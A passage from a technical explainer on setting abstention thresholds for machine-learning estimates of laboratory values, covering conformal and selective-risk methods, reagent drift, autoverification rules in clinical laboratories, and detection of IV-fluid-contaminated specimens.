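### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The calculation so far assumes that the model's own spread is accurate, but it may be too small. Statisticians have developed methods that rely instead on held-out cases, which are past patients whose glucose the laboratory measured but whose data the model did not train on.

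One is conformal prediction. With 999 held-out patients and an α of 1%, it works as follows:

1. For each held-out patient, divide the size of the model's error by the spread that the model gave.
2. Sort the 999 ratios and take the 990th smallest, q. (The position is (n + 1)(1 − α), where n is the number of patients.)
3. For a new patient, calculate an interval that extends q × s on either side of the estimate.
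4. Release the estimate if q × s is no larger than the allowable error.

If the model's spreads were correct and its errors normally distributed, q would be about 2.58. Suppose q is instead 3.2 because the model is overconfident. The estimate with a spread of 3 then has an interval of ±9.6 mg/dL, so the laboratory withholds it.

The intervals will contain the measured value for at least 99% of new patients on average, whatever the model and the shape of its errors. But this average includes the patients whose estimates the laboratory withholds. If the laboratory releases only 5% of estimates, the 1% of intervals that miss could all be among them, and one in five released intervals would then miss the measured value. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes the same problem in conformal risk control, which extends the method from intervals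 to other kinds of loss.

Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, trace the problem to the selection step, which can make the accepted new case unlike the past cases used to set the interval. For models that choose among categories, they set the selection threshold using the past cases and the new case together, then calibrate only on the cases that pass it. This requires at least 1/α − 1 accepted past cases, which is 4 for an α of 20%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. If the model accepts one case in twenty, getting 999 accepted cases takes about 20,000 patients.

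Geifman and El-Yaniv's method controls the selective risk directly. The user chooses a maximum risk and a probability δ that the guarantee may fail. The algorithm ranks the held-out cases by confidence and tries a threshold. It counts the accepted cases, n, and the wrong answers among them, k, and then solves this equation for b:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The sum is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were b, so b is an upper bound on the true rate. If b is below the maximum risk, the algorithm lowers the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, it raises the threshold. Each step halves the range of thresholds left to search. Each threshold tried is another chance for the bound to be wrong by chance, so δ′ is δ divided by the number of steps.

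With 5,000 held-out patients, there are 13 steps. For a maximum risk of 1% and a δ of 5%, a threshold that accepts 1,000 of these patients passes only if at most two estimates are wrong. Four errors would be an observed rate of only 0.4%, but the upper bound would be about 1.3%. For a maximum risk of 0.1%, even 5,000 correct estimates out of 5,000 would not be enough. The strictest of the three sources for α therefore sets the limit that is hardest to verify.

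Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Their classifier was right 93.5% of the time. With a maximum risk of 1% and a δ of 0.1%, it gave an answer for 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

A less accurate model has to decline far more often. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applied the same algorithm to models that identify molecules from mass spectra, a kind of chemical fingerprint. The main model ranked the correct molecule first for only 13% of spectra, and the algorithm could guarantee a low risk for only a small part of the data. When the correct molecule only had to be in the top 20, the model succeeded 48% of the time. It could then answer up to 87% of spectra, but with a maximum risk of 50%.

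Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, offer a simpler count, and one of their examples is a numerical prediction that counts as wrong if it misses by more than a fixed tolerance. Each case gets a score for how risky it looks. The laboratory releases a new estimate if

(1 + number of wrong past estimates that looked at least as safe) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 past patients and an α of 1%, that means at most nine wrong estimates among the past estimates that looked at least as safe as the new one. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but a poor score leads to more abstention. The guarantee limits the chance, across all patients, that an estimate is both released and wrong, so if the laboratory releases 20% of estimates, up to 5% of those could be wrong. A second procedure takes a batch of new patients and limits the expected share of errors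 among the released estimates, which is what a laboratory usually wants to know. Both procedures can also use a loss that grows with the size of the error, so that an error of 90 mg/dL counts more than one of 9 mg/dL.

All these methods treat the laboratory's measurement as the truth, but it has errors too. If the model's errors have an SD of 3 mg/dL and the analyser's have an SD of 2 mg/dL, the differences between their results have an SD of √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 mg/dL, and only 97% are within 8 mg/dL. The model would appear to fail a 99% requirement that it meets. The comparison also will not reveal a bias they share, as when the model learned from an analyser that reads high.

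A guarantee for the average patient may also fail for a particular group. Feng, Sondhi and colleagues (2019), in *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees*, suggest measuring how often the intervals contain the true value within groups chosen in advance. For glucose, those groups should include patients with low blood sugar, who are few and have the most to lose from a wrong estimate. Feng and colleagues also train the model to abstain. Their method penalizes it by a fixed amount, which the user must choose, for each case it declines, and also penalizes it for answering where it has seen few similar patients.

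### When the laboratory changes its reagents

The guarantees assume that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of the data. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the slightly stronger assumption that all cases are drawn independently from the same population. Under both assumptions, patients can differ from one another, but the new patient must not differ systematically from the past ones.

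Laboratories regularly introduce such differences. Suppose a model estimates glucose partly from other blood tests, and a new lot of reagent for one of those tests raises the model's estimates by 3 mg/dL. An estimate with a stated spread of 3 now has a 95.2% chance of being within the limit instead of 99.2%, so errors become about six times as common. The model's confidence may not change, and the same estimates would then pass the threshold as before. A new glucose analyser can have a similar effect if it reads differently from the one that supplied the held-out measurements.

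Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, list reagent lots and analyser platforms among the changes that can shift a model's data once the model is in use. A model may fail on a different platform even when the test has the same name and unit. They recommend checking a model locally before use and monitoring it afterwards. For models that estimate a quantity, they also ask for the evidence laboratories expect of a new measuring method, including bias, imprecision and agreement with the reference system.

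A partial statistical remedy is to give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, as Bai and Jin do when they extend their method to a changed population. This helps if, for example, the laboratory starts to serve more elderly patients. But it requires the relationship between the model's inputs and the true value to stay the same, and a new reagent lot changes that relationship because the same reading now corresponds to a different true value. The laboratory would then need new held-out cases from the new lot, thousands of them at a maximum risk of 0.1%, and it might use up the lot before it had collected them.

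Raising the threshold isn't a safe response to drift either. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) trained a model on early film ratings and tested it on later ones, using the number of past ratings as its measure of confidence. Withholding the least certain 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035, higher than with no abstention. The count measured how much data the model had about a person or film, not whether tastes had changed. Withholding the 25% of predictions on which five copies of the model disagreed most worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001. A count of a patient's past blood tests could mislead a laboratory in the same way after a change of reagent.

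### How accurate are current models?

*LabTOP* (2025) describes a model that predicts laboratory results from patients' electronic records. Five of the model's average errors appear below beside the federal limits.

| Test | Average error | Average percentage error | Federal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 48.8 mg/dL | 20.0% | ±8% or 6 mg/dL |
| Creatinine | 0.22 mg/dL | 13.6% | ±10% or 0.2 mg/dL |
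| Hemoglobin | 0.65 g/dL | 6.7% | ±4% |
| Potassium | 0.84 mmol/L | 5.1% | ±0.3 mmol/L |
| Sodium | 1.40 mmol/L | 3.3% | ±4 mmol/L |

For glucose, the average percentage error is two and a half times the limit. If the hemoglobin errors are normally distributed and unbiased, a little over a third of the estimates are within 4%. For potassium, an error of 5% is about 0.2 mmol/L at an ordinary concentration, so the average error of 0.84 probably reflects a few very large errors, which an abstention rule might catch.

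Sodium is the exception because, on the same assumption, about 98% of the model's sodium estimates would be within the limit, enough to meet a requirement of 80% or 90% without any abstention. The body keeps sodium within a narrow range, so a prediction close to the usual value is rarely far off. But the average error has an uncertainty of ±1.09, so the model's true accuracy could be much worse.

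*One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) tested several models on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records from Boston. It reports R², the share of the variation between results that a model accounts for. One of the better models for glucose had an R² of 0.20, so the SD of its errors was √0.8, or 89%, of the SD of the glucose values. If the glucose values had an SD of 50 mg/dL, about 14% of estimates would be within 8 mg/dL of the truth. For creatinine, repeating the patient's last measured value gave an R² of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for a transformer model trained on the records. For platelets, the figures were 0.91 and 0.84.

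Biology also limits what a model can predict from old results. *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers* (2026) estimates how much HbA1c varies within one person over time, and finds a CV of 8.6% in one set of records and 4.8% in another. If values are normally distributed, a model that had each person's exact long-term average but no information about their current state would be within the 8% limit for about 65% of its estimates in the first set and 90% in the second. The federal limit is for laboratories that have a current blood sample, and a model without one may be unable to meet a strict α for most patients, however well its developers train it.

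An ECG carries information about the patient's current state, and *ECG for laboratory values* (2026) uses it to estimate NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart failure. The evaluation includes a Bland–Altman analysis, which gives the range that contains about 95% of the differences between estimate and measurement. If that range fits inside the allowable error, about 95% of estimates are acceptable. An abstention rule also needs to identify which estimates to withhold, and this analysis can't do that because it pools all patients. Another part of the evaluation excludes estimates below zero because the software can't handle them. A concentration can't be negative, so a laboratory would know these estimates were wrong.

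These four papers measure accuracy with average errors, R² and agreement with the laboratory. None of those measures gives the share of estimates within the allowable error. A developer could easily calculate that share from the same individual errors used to calculate the average.

### Setting the threshold by coverage

Some developers avoid choosing α by limiting how often the model may decline. *SweetDeep* (Henriques, Elhassar and colleagues, 2025) describes a small neural network that uses smartwatch recordings, age and family history to judge whether a person has type 2 diabetes. Henriques and colleagues trained and tested it on 285 people, 123 of whom had the disease. The model averages its probabilities over about 20 recordings per person. If the result is between 42% and 58%, it outputs "Don't Know" and refers the person for blood tests. The researchers chose this band so that the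 model would abstain on at most 10% of people.

The model declined to answer for 27 people, and accuracy rose from 82.5% to 84.5%. Its first choice must therefore have been right for 17 of the 27 and wrong for 10. Abstention removed 10 of its 50 mistakes, leaving 40 wrong answers among the remaining 258. Henriques and colleagues say that the higher accuracy is not a genuine gain in the model's ability.

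Under Chow's rule, this band makes sense only if a wrong answer is less than 2.4 times as bad as a "Don't Know", because a model that answers at 58% confidence has a 42% chance of being wrong. That ratio is hard to defend when a "Don't Know" leads to a blood test and a wrong answer may leave diabetes untreated. The 10% cap keeps the tool convenient, and the error rate results from that cap instead of being chosen.

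The band also misses people who fit neither of the model's categories. Henriques and colleagues left 153 people with prediabetes out of the training data and later ran the model on them. Many received probabilities near 0 or near 1, well outside the "Don't Know" band.

Starting from a required accuracy, by contrast, may leave a model that hardly ever answers. Doku also used 10,000 admissions from MIMIC-IV to test a model that assigns hospital patients to one of 12 care pathways. The test shows how quickly coverage can fall, although the task doesn't involve estimating blood values.

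| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 38.7% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

Accuracy improves with each increase in the threshold, so the confidence score ranks the cases usefully. To reach an average accuracy of 80%, the proficiency testing figure, the hospital would need a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, and the model would answer between 8% and 23% of cases. For 90%, it would answer between 3% and 8%. No threshold in the table reaches 99%, let alone the 99.9% of a sound laboratory method. The 98.6% in the last row is based on about 90 patients, so one more mistake would lower it by about a percentage point.

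Most of this loss comes from the model's low starting accuracy of 35%. The image classifier, which started at 93.5%, could meet a 1% error limit and still answer more than three-quarters of cases. Among blood tests, sodium may have a starting accuracy close to the classifier's, while glucose is much closer to the care pathways.

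## Automatic release of routine results

Many clinical laboratories already use autoverification, in which software checks each finished result, releases it if it passes every check, and otherwise holds it for a person to review. In the terms of selective prediction, the analyser's measurement is the answer, the checks are the selection function, holding a result is abstaining, and an error is a released result that the software should have held. Coverage is typically between 70% and 85%, much higher than for most models that estimate a value from other data, because the analyser has measured the patient's own blood.

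### The checks, one at a time

*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the auto-verification rules at a 535-bed university hospital in Turkey, whose laboratory runs about 270,000 tests a month. The software applies all the rules at once and sends any result that breaks one to a specialist, along with the name of the rule.

Some checks concern the analyser. If a control sample falls outside its limits, automatic release stops. The analyser also sends error codes, for example when it detects a clot, but not every code signals a fault. Marquardt, Stang and colleagues (2019), in *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines*, note that an "H" may only mean that the result is above the reference interval, the range expected in healthy people. Another check is for hemolysis, in which red blood cells burst and release potassium into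 the sample.

An analyser can measure a substance only within a certain range. If a result is above it, the laboratory dilutes the sample and measures again. Results below the range are sometimes harmless. For example, C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, is often too low to measure in healthy people, so the Turkish laboratory releases those results automatically.

A critical value is one so abnormal that the patient may need immediate treatment. The software holds it until somebody has told the clinician. Unlike the other rules, which hold results because the measurement is in doubt, this one holds even an accurate result, such as a potassium of 6.8 mmol/L, because it is too important to send out without a phone call.

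The delta check compares a result with the patient's previous one, if there is one from the past 90 days. Even a stable patient's results vary, so Çinpolat calculates how large a change the software should ignore:

limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVA² + CVI²)

CVA is the analyser's imprecision, and CVI is the variation within one person. The √2 allows for variation in both results. The 1.96 means about 5% of patients whose condition has not changed will exceed the limit. For potassium, the limit is a change of 14.4%.

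Laboratories use the delta check largely to catch samples from the wrong patient. *A highly accurate delta check method using deep learning* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2021) says that the check misses too many of these mix-ups and raises too many false alarms. Mix-ups are hard to detect from potassium, for example, because it varies so little between healthy people that swapping a sample at 4.2 mmol/L with one at 4.5 changes the result by only 7%. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* notes that the check also can't run on a new patient.

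Finally, consistency rules compare different tests on the same sample. Direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so it can't exceed the total. Potassium above 7 mmol/L together with low calcium suggests that an additive from another tube has contaminated the sample.

Two invented patients show how the rules combine. Both have a potassium result inside a reference interval of 3.5–5.1 mmol/L.

| Check | Patient A: 4.4 mmol/L | Patient B: 4.9 mmol/L |
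|---|---|---|
| Quality control | in limits | in limits |
| Instrument flags | none | none |
| Hemolysis | below the limit | below the limit |
| Measuring range | inside | inside |
| Critical value | no | no |
| Reference interval | inside | inside |
| Delta check | last result 4.2, up 5% | last result 4.0, up 22.5% |
| Consistency with other tests | no conflict | no conflict |
| **Outcome** | **released** | **held** |

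The software holds patient B's result even though 4.9 is a normal potassium level. A technologist would check the label and the patient's other results, and might repeat the test. If the patient has just started a potassium supplement, the result may well be correct.

The software can also hold one result and release the others from the same tube. Titus (2022) reports that when a sample at the Mayo Clinic is hemolyzed, the software holds the potassium result and releases the rest of the panel, and the laboratory asks for a new sample.

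### Who sets the rules and who approves them

Two CLSI guidelines cover autoverification. AUTO10, *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (2006), explains how to build and test the rules but is not intended to provide limits for individual tests. Under AUTO10, the laboratory director is responsible for choosing the rules and should approve the validation plan before testing starts. AUTO15, by Marquardt and colleagues (2019), goes through the work discipline by discipline. It also leaves the limits to the laboratory, because they depend on the instrument, the reagents and the patients. It warns that rule sets bought from a vendor can be "ineffective and potentially dangerous" if staff don't understand these differences. CLSI reviewed AUTO15 in June 2025 and left it unchanged.

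AUTO15 calls a release rate of 50% acceptable and says that more than 95% may be possible, but each laboratory must decide how many wrong releases to accept.

CAP's accreditation checklist and the international standard ISO 15189 both require laboratories to check that an autoverification system works before using it, according to *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021). CAP also requires a new check after any change that could affect the rules. A laboratory can feed simulated results into the software, which covers almost every combination cheaply, or it can follow real samples through the whole system.

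After the Mayo Clinic installed a new analyser, a technologist noticed that the software had released a result from a hemolysed sample. The new machine used a different message for hemolysis, and the software didn't recognise it for three tests. A simulation that used the old message would not have found the fault. The clinic now has a written plan for testing changes, and the medical director and a technical specialist both sign off the results.

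Jin and colleagues checked 833 rules and deleted 51 that didn't work as intended. Most failures came from human errors, such as a letter in the wrong case. They cite a Chinese standard that recommends validating a new system for at least three months or on at least 50,000 reports, and rechecking it every year on at least 5,000 reports or for ten working days. If reviewers found no wrong release in 5,000 released reports, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the true rate of wrong releases was below about 0.06%. That sample is therefore large enough to test a fairly strict maximum rate, but the maximum has to be set first.

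### Allowable error as a release limit

Some laboratories use allowable error in their release rules, though not to control how often a released result is wrong. For most chemistry tests, Çinpolat's laboratory extends the reference interval at both ends by the allowable error, which it takes mainly from the CLIA limits and data on biological variation. If the upper end for potassium is 5.1 mmol/L and the allowable error is 0.3 mmol/L, the software would release results up to 5.4 mmol/L.

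The laboratory went back to the plain reference interval for potassium and other electrolytes. During validation, specialists noticed that unstable voltage and changes in the water supply were slightly shifting some results. The shifts were too small for the delta check to catch, so the software kept releasing the results.

*Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of release limit on about two million past results. With the reference interval alone, the software released 77% of results. Adding the allowable error raised this to 83%, and using the middle 96% of the laboratory's past results as the limits raised it to 85%. For HDL cholesterol, adding the allowable error raised the rate from 56% to 85%. Under this kind of rule, a more lenient accuracy standard allows a larger error, so people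 check fewer results.

A hospital in Shanghai had used allowable error differently, as the largest change its delta checks would accept. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hospital replaced those limits, and others chosen by experienced staff, with percentiles of its past data. Each check was generally meant to stop no more than 10% of reports. The new delta check for the liver enzyme ALT accepts changes from a 57% fall to a 285% rise.

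Zhu and colleagues tested the old and new systems on 20,996 reports from 20 hospitals, taking an expert panel's verdict as correct. The share of reports released rose from 49.5% to 73.9%. Wrongly held reports fell from 8,997 to 4,119, while wrongly released ones rose from 203 to 442. Of the 5,117 additional reports the new system released, 239 (4.7%) should have been held. By Chow's rule, the change was worthwhile only if a wrong release is less than about 21 times as bad as a manual review. The hospital had set its limits by workload, without examining that ratio.

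Loh, Tan and colleagues tested release limits against allowable error most directly, in *An Objective Approach to Deriving the Clinical Performance of Autoverification Limits*. They took about 5,000 past results for each of 12 tests and set limits that would hold back the highest and lowest 5%. They then increased every result by the error that an Australasian quality program allows and calculated how many would exceed the upper limit. For potassium, where the allowable error is 5%, only 17.4% did. A true value of 4.2 mmol/L becomes 4.4, still well inside the release limits of 3.8–4.8. The figure was 50% for chloride, which varies very little between people, and 6.3% for ALT, barely more than the 5% that the upper limit would hold back without the added error.

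Loh and colleagues also double these figures because errors can go in either direction. That gives a detection rate of 100% for chloride, which can't be right when half of the shifted results are still inside the limits. A result can't be both too high and too low, so the undoubled figures are the better guide. They imply that release limits catch gross errors but miss most errors of about the allowable size, which laboratories have to rely on quality control to catch.

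### Machine learning in place of rules

In *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026) trained models on 80% of 63,201 blood counts from one year at a hospital in southern Thailand and tested them on the remaining 12,641. The models received the patient's age and sex, the counts, the analyser's warning flags, and internal signals that laboratories don't normally report.

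A result counted as unfit for release if the sample contained immature or atypical white cells or clumped platelets, or if the analyser's breakdown of white cell types differed too much from a manual count. The researchers took the allowable biases for this comparison from a CLSI guideline, and they ranged from 5% for neutrophils to 42% for basophils. Of the 19,540 unfit results, 18,703 exceeded these limits, so an accuracy standard defined almost all of the errors in this study.

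The researchers set the release threshold so that the model would hold back either 95% or 97.5% of the unfit results (its recall). The counts below are calculated from their published rates for the hospital's existing rules and for the best model, which used XGBoost.

| System | Coverage | Wrongly released | Selective risk | Wrongly held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's rules | 35% | 432 | 9.8% | 4,756 |
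| XGBoost, 95% recall | 58% | 194 | 2.7% | 1,619 |
| XGBoost, 97.5% recall | 48% | 97 | 1.6% | 2,712 |

At both thresholds, the model released more results than the rules and made fewer mistakes. Raising recall from 95% to 97.5% prevented 97 wrong releases but added 1,093 unnecessary reviews. The researchers chose the two recall levels in advance as safety targets, but did not derive them from the consequences of either kind of mistake.

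A recall target alone doesn't determine the selective risk, which also depends on the share of results that are unfit. In this hospital that share was 31%. If it were 5% and the model performed equally well, the threshold for 95% recall would give a selective risk of 0.3% instead of 2.7%.

The comparison with the rules is probably biased in the model's favor. The hospital's rules require a hematocrit (the share of blood volume taken up by red cells) of at least 36%, but a low hematocrit wasn't one of the study's reasons for calling a result unfit. Among results fit for release, the average hematocrit was 37% with an SD of 5.9. If the values are normally distributed, that rule alone would hold about four in ten of these results, and the study would count each as wrongly held.

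Recall could also be somewhat different on new patients, because the researchers probably set the thresholds on the test cases themselves. Recall on the test set was 95.04% and 97.52%, very close to the targets. Another limitation is that the models had no delta check, because they couldn't handle missing earlier results. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol call the benefit moderate.

They cite an earlier system for chemistry reports, an ensemble that combines the three best-performing of several algorithms. It covered 52 tests and passed 89.6% of reports. In a double-blind comparison with experienced laboratory staff, whose judgement was the reference standard, its false-negative rate was 0.95 per thousand. If that rate is a share of all reports, about one in 940 released reports was invalid. If it is a share of invalid reports only, at most one in 9,000 was. The system held the other 10.4%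 of reports, so it wrongly held at most that share.

The ensemble also produced nearly 80% fewer "invalid reports" than a rule-based system. These are reports that the software declined to pass, so the figure describes a reduction in staff workload, not in the number of wrong results that reached doctors.

Such studies may not predict performance in routine use. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026), a review of AI in clinical chemistry, found that the evidence for many applications comes mainly from past data or from tests within the laboratory that developed them.

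### When "correct" means that a person agreed

The chemistry ensemble was scored as correct when it agreed with the staff. If staff routinely release results from samples that stood too long before analysis, a model trained on their decisions will do the same, and those releases will count as successes. Blinding stops the reviewers from copying the software, but it can't remove a habit the software has already learned from staff who share it with the reviewers.

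Reviewers also disagree with each other. Ünlü Gül and colleagues asked seven of them, including biochemists and laboratory technicians, to judge the same 328 reports. The strictest would have held 95 and the most lenient 33. The software had released 255 of the reports, and each reviewer objected to between 6 and 45 of these. Its selective risk therefore ranged from 2.4% to 17.6%, depending on which reviewer was treated as correct. The reviewers' agreement with the software, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.39 to 0.63.

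Zhu and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring at least two technologists to agree and the panel to approve. Consensus evens out personal quirks but doesn't remove habits that the whole profession shares.

Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić report much better figures in *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results*. Their software released 198,879 of 246,579 results, and seven specialists objected to 45 of those releases, about one in 4,400. The specialists thought it had wrongly held another 2,057. However, two of the seven had helped define the rules, so some of the agreement may come from specialists judging their own work.

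The blood count study has a more independent standard, because a manual count is a second measurement of the same blood, but each count covers only a small sample of cells. If a technologist counts 200 white cells and 60% are neutrophils, chance alone gives that percentage an SD of about 3.5 points, while a 5% bias limit allows a difference of only 3 points. For some of the "unfit" results, the analyser may have been right and the manual count wrong. Loh and colleagues avoid human judgement by adding errors of known size, but they have to assume that the original results were correct.

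Human review can still find problems that the rules miss, as it did with the electrolytes in Çinpolat's laboratory. A laboratory could learn more from human review by having staff check a random sample of released results and remeasure the doubtful ones to settle disagreements between staff and the rules.

Evidence about patient harm is thinner still. Miler and colleagues used failure mode and effects analysis, in which experts score how serious a mistake would be, how often it would happen and how easily somebody would notice it. All 45 wrong releases got a risk score of zero, but the researchers had no clinical details about the patients, so the score is a judgement about likely harm. Jin and colleagues say that more than 3.5 million reports were released automatically without a clinical complaint, but a doctor who receives a wrong but plausible potassium result has no reason to complain.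 None of these studies derives its release threshold from harm to patients.

### How much time it saves

At Çinpolat's hospital, the median time from a sample's arrival to a verified result fell from 47 to 41 minutes for emergency tests and from 80 to 68 minutes for routine ones. The share of results that missed the laboratory's time target fell from 6.4% to 5.8%. These figures compare one month before the change with one month after it, with similar staffing, equipment and workload.

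The gain is modest partly because a person must still review most tubes. The software released 71% of individual results but cleared every test in only 21% of tubes. The more tests a tube has, the more likely it is that at least one result will be held for review. If ten tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm from the delta check, and the alarms are independent, about 40% of tubes from stable patients will have at least one false alarm.

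The thyroid system saved more time, reducing median turnaround time from 122.1 to 88.6 minutes with a release rate of 77.8%. Thyroid profiles contain only a few tests, which may help. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol did not measure turnaround time, so it is unknown whether their model's higher coverage would get blood counts to doctors sooner. Çinpolat did measure it, but nobody compared the software's decisions with a manual review of all the same samples, so the software's rate of wrong releases is also unknown.

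## Contaminated and mislabelled specimens

A laboratory can measure a blood sample accurately and still report a dangerous result if the sample contains infusion fluid or came from the wrong patient. The Clinical Chemistry Podcast (2024) explains that results from contaminated samples are analytically accurate but do not reflect the patient's blood and should not guide treatment. Allowable error limits do not protect against either problem because they cover only the measurement.

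### Infusion fluid in the tube

Many hospital patients receive fluid through a catheter in a vein, and nurses sometimes draw blood from the same line to spare the patient another needle. If they don't pause the infusion and discard the first few millilitres, some of the fluid ends up in the tube. The fluid's share of the sample is the mixture ratio, m, and the analyser measures

measured value = (1 − m) × true value + m × concentration in the fluid

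The table applies this to an invented patient with a mixture ratio of 0.10. The fluid compositions come from *Intravenous fluid-induced specimen contamination and detection strategies in clinical laboratories*, a 2025 review by Shean, Maucione and Spies.

| Test | True value | With normal saline | With lactated Ringer's | With 5% dextrose in water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 140 | 141 | 139 | 126 |
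| Chloride (mmol/L) | 102 | 107 | 103 | 92 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Calcium (mg/dL) | 9.0 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 100 | 90 | 90 | 590 |

Dextrose solution in a specimen makes a healthy person look severely diabetic, and a doctor who responds with insulin could kill the patient. Contamination with lactated Ringer's is harder to detect and usually less harmful, because the fluid resembles blood so closely that most results hardly change.

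The one use of allowable error here is to define how much fluid matters. Spies and Farnsworth (2024), in *Impact and frequency of IV fluid contamination on basic metabolic panel results*, simulated contamination in 928,742 panels of eight common chemistry tests from a St. Louis hospital. For each test, they found the mixture ratio at which half of the results were off by more than the allowable error. With saline, it was 0.07 for chloride, 0.12 for calcium and 0.14 for potassium. With dextrose solutions, a ratio of 0.01 was enough for glucose. They suggest 0.10 as a rough general threshold but note that there is no consensus on it.

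They used the old CLIA limits. If the true potassium is 4.0 mmol/L, the error from saline contamination reaches the old limit of 0.5 mmol/L when saline makes up 12.5% of the specimen, and the new limit of 0.3 mmol/L at 7.5%. The new limit, written to catch inaccurate analysers, therefore also lowers the amount of contamination that counts as an error.

At a contamination ratio of 0.10 with saline, 51% of calcium results would carry the wrong flag, for example "low" instead of normal. Laboratory staff mostly notice samples with much heavier contamination. In the samples that technologists at the hospital had caught, the median ratio was 0.18 for fluids containing dextrose and 0.24 for the others.

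Automated detectors have the same difficulty with mild contamination. *Design of an algorithm for the detection of intravenous fluid contamination*, by Rios Campillo, Sanz de Pedro and colleagues, describes a rule that tracks 11 substances infusions usually lack, so the fluid need not be identified. The rule raises an alarm when more than 60% of these substances have fallen by more than 20% since the last sample. According to Shean and colleagues, it catches 64% of contaminated samples and wrongly flags about 5% of clean ones. If 1% of samples are contaminated, only about 11% of its alarms will be correct.

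Shean and colleagues also describe an unsupervised model, built from 2.5 million panels, that maps each panel by its resemblance to others. Experts agreed with 78 of 100 alarms, and the laboratory's usual checks had missed 58 of those. Yet the model caught only 3% of simulated samples with 10% saline. *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* (2025) presents the same group's later, more sensitive combination of models, trained on simulated contamination. Over a year, it flagged 2.5% of panels, compared with 0.1% for the usual checks. Expert reviewers disagreed with many of the extra alarms, and no reference test exists to determine which alarms were correct.

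### The fall and recovery in blood counts

Infusion fluids contain no blood cells, so contamination lowers every part of a blood count by the same proportion. The values return to their earlier level in the next properly drawn sample. Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, trained models to recognise this pattern at two US centres, in Utah and St. Louis.

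Each model received the hemoglobin, platelets and white cells from one blood count, the changes since the previous count, and the changes to the next one. The researchers had no large collection of confirmed contamination cases, so they simulated contamination by adjusting the values in half of the training counts as if the blood had been diluted. They trained on 278,447 sets of three counts in Utah and 945,736 in St. Louis.

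The researchers set the alarm threshold so that at least 80% of alarms would be correct, as judged by experts who reviewed patients' charts. On 1,000 randomly chosen sets from each centre, 81% of alarms were correct, but the models found only 40% of the contaminated counts in Utah and 35% in St. Louis. In the 2024 data, the models flagged 2.0% of 110,299 sets and 2.3% of about 322,000.

Maucione and colleagues therefore estimate that about 2% of these inpatient counts are contaminated, which is probably too low. If 81% of the Utah alarms are right and those correct alarms account for 40% of the true cases, the actual rate is 2.0% × 0.81 / 0.40, or about 4%. An earlier manual review by the same group also found about 4%. The same correction gives about 5% in St. Louis, though each correction depends on only a few dozen contaminated samples.

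The most common threshold for transfusing red cells is a hemoglobin of 7 g/dL. The median mixture ratio among the flagged counts was 0.13 in Utah and 0.14 in St. Louis. At a ratio of 0.13, a true hemoglobin of 7.8 g/dL is measured as 6.8, which is below the threshold. The researchers looked for transfusions that might have resulted from such errors. They included a transfusion if the models had flagged the pre-transfusion count and the hemoglobin afterwards was above 8 g/dL and higher than in both earlier counts.

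In 2024, 686 transfusions in Utah (9%) and 1,690 in St. Louis (6%) met these conditions. The percentages exclude the roughly 40% of transfusions at the two centres that had too few blood counts to assess. At the median US price of about $210 a unit, one unit for each of the transfusions that met the conditions would cost about $500,000. Chart reviewers agreed that 158 of 165 such transfusions were potentially unnecessary, but the researchers had developed the conditions on those same cases, so agreement on new cases may be lower.

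Chemistry panels from a second tube provide better evidence that the contamination is real. Among flagged counts with a ratio of at least 0.10, 4,143 had a chemistry panel drawn within five minutes, and 82% of those panels also showed contamination.

The models can't stop a bad result from being released, because they rely on hemoglobin recovering in the next sample, and by then the doctor may have transfused the patient. They also need both a previous and a later count, which only 38% of counts in Utah and 46% in St. Louis had. A model used to decide whether to release a result would have to rely on the fall in hemoglobin alone, which bleeding also causes.

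### Another patient's blood

Hospitals call it "wrong blood in tube" when a nurse puts one patient's name on another patient's blood. The sample itself may be normal, but the consequences range from a missed diagnosis to a fatal transfusion of the wrong blood group.

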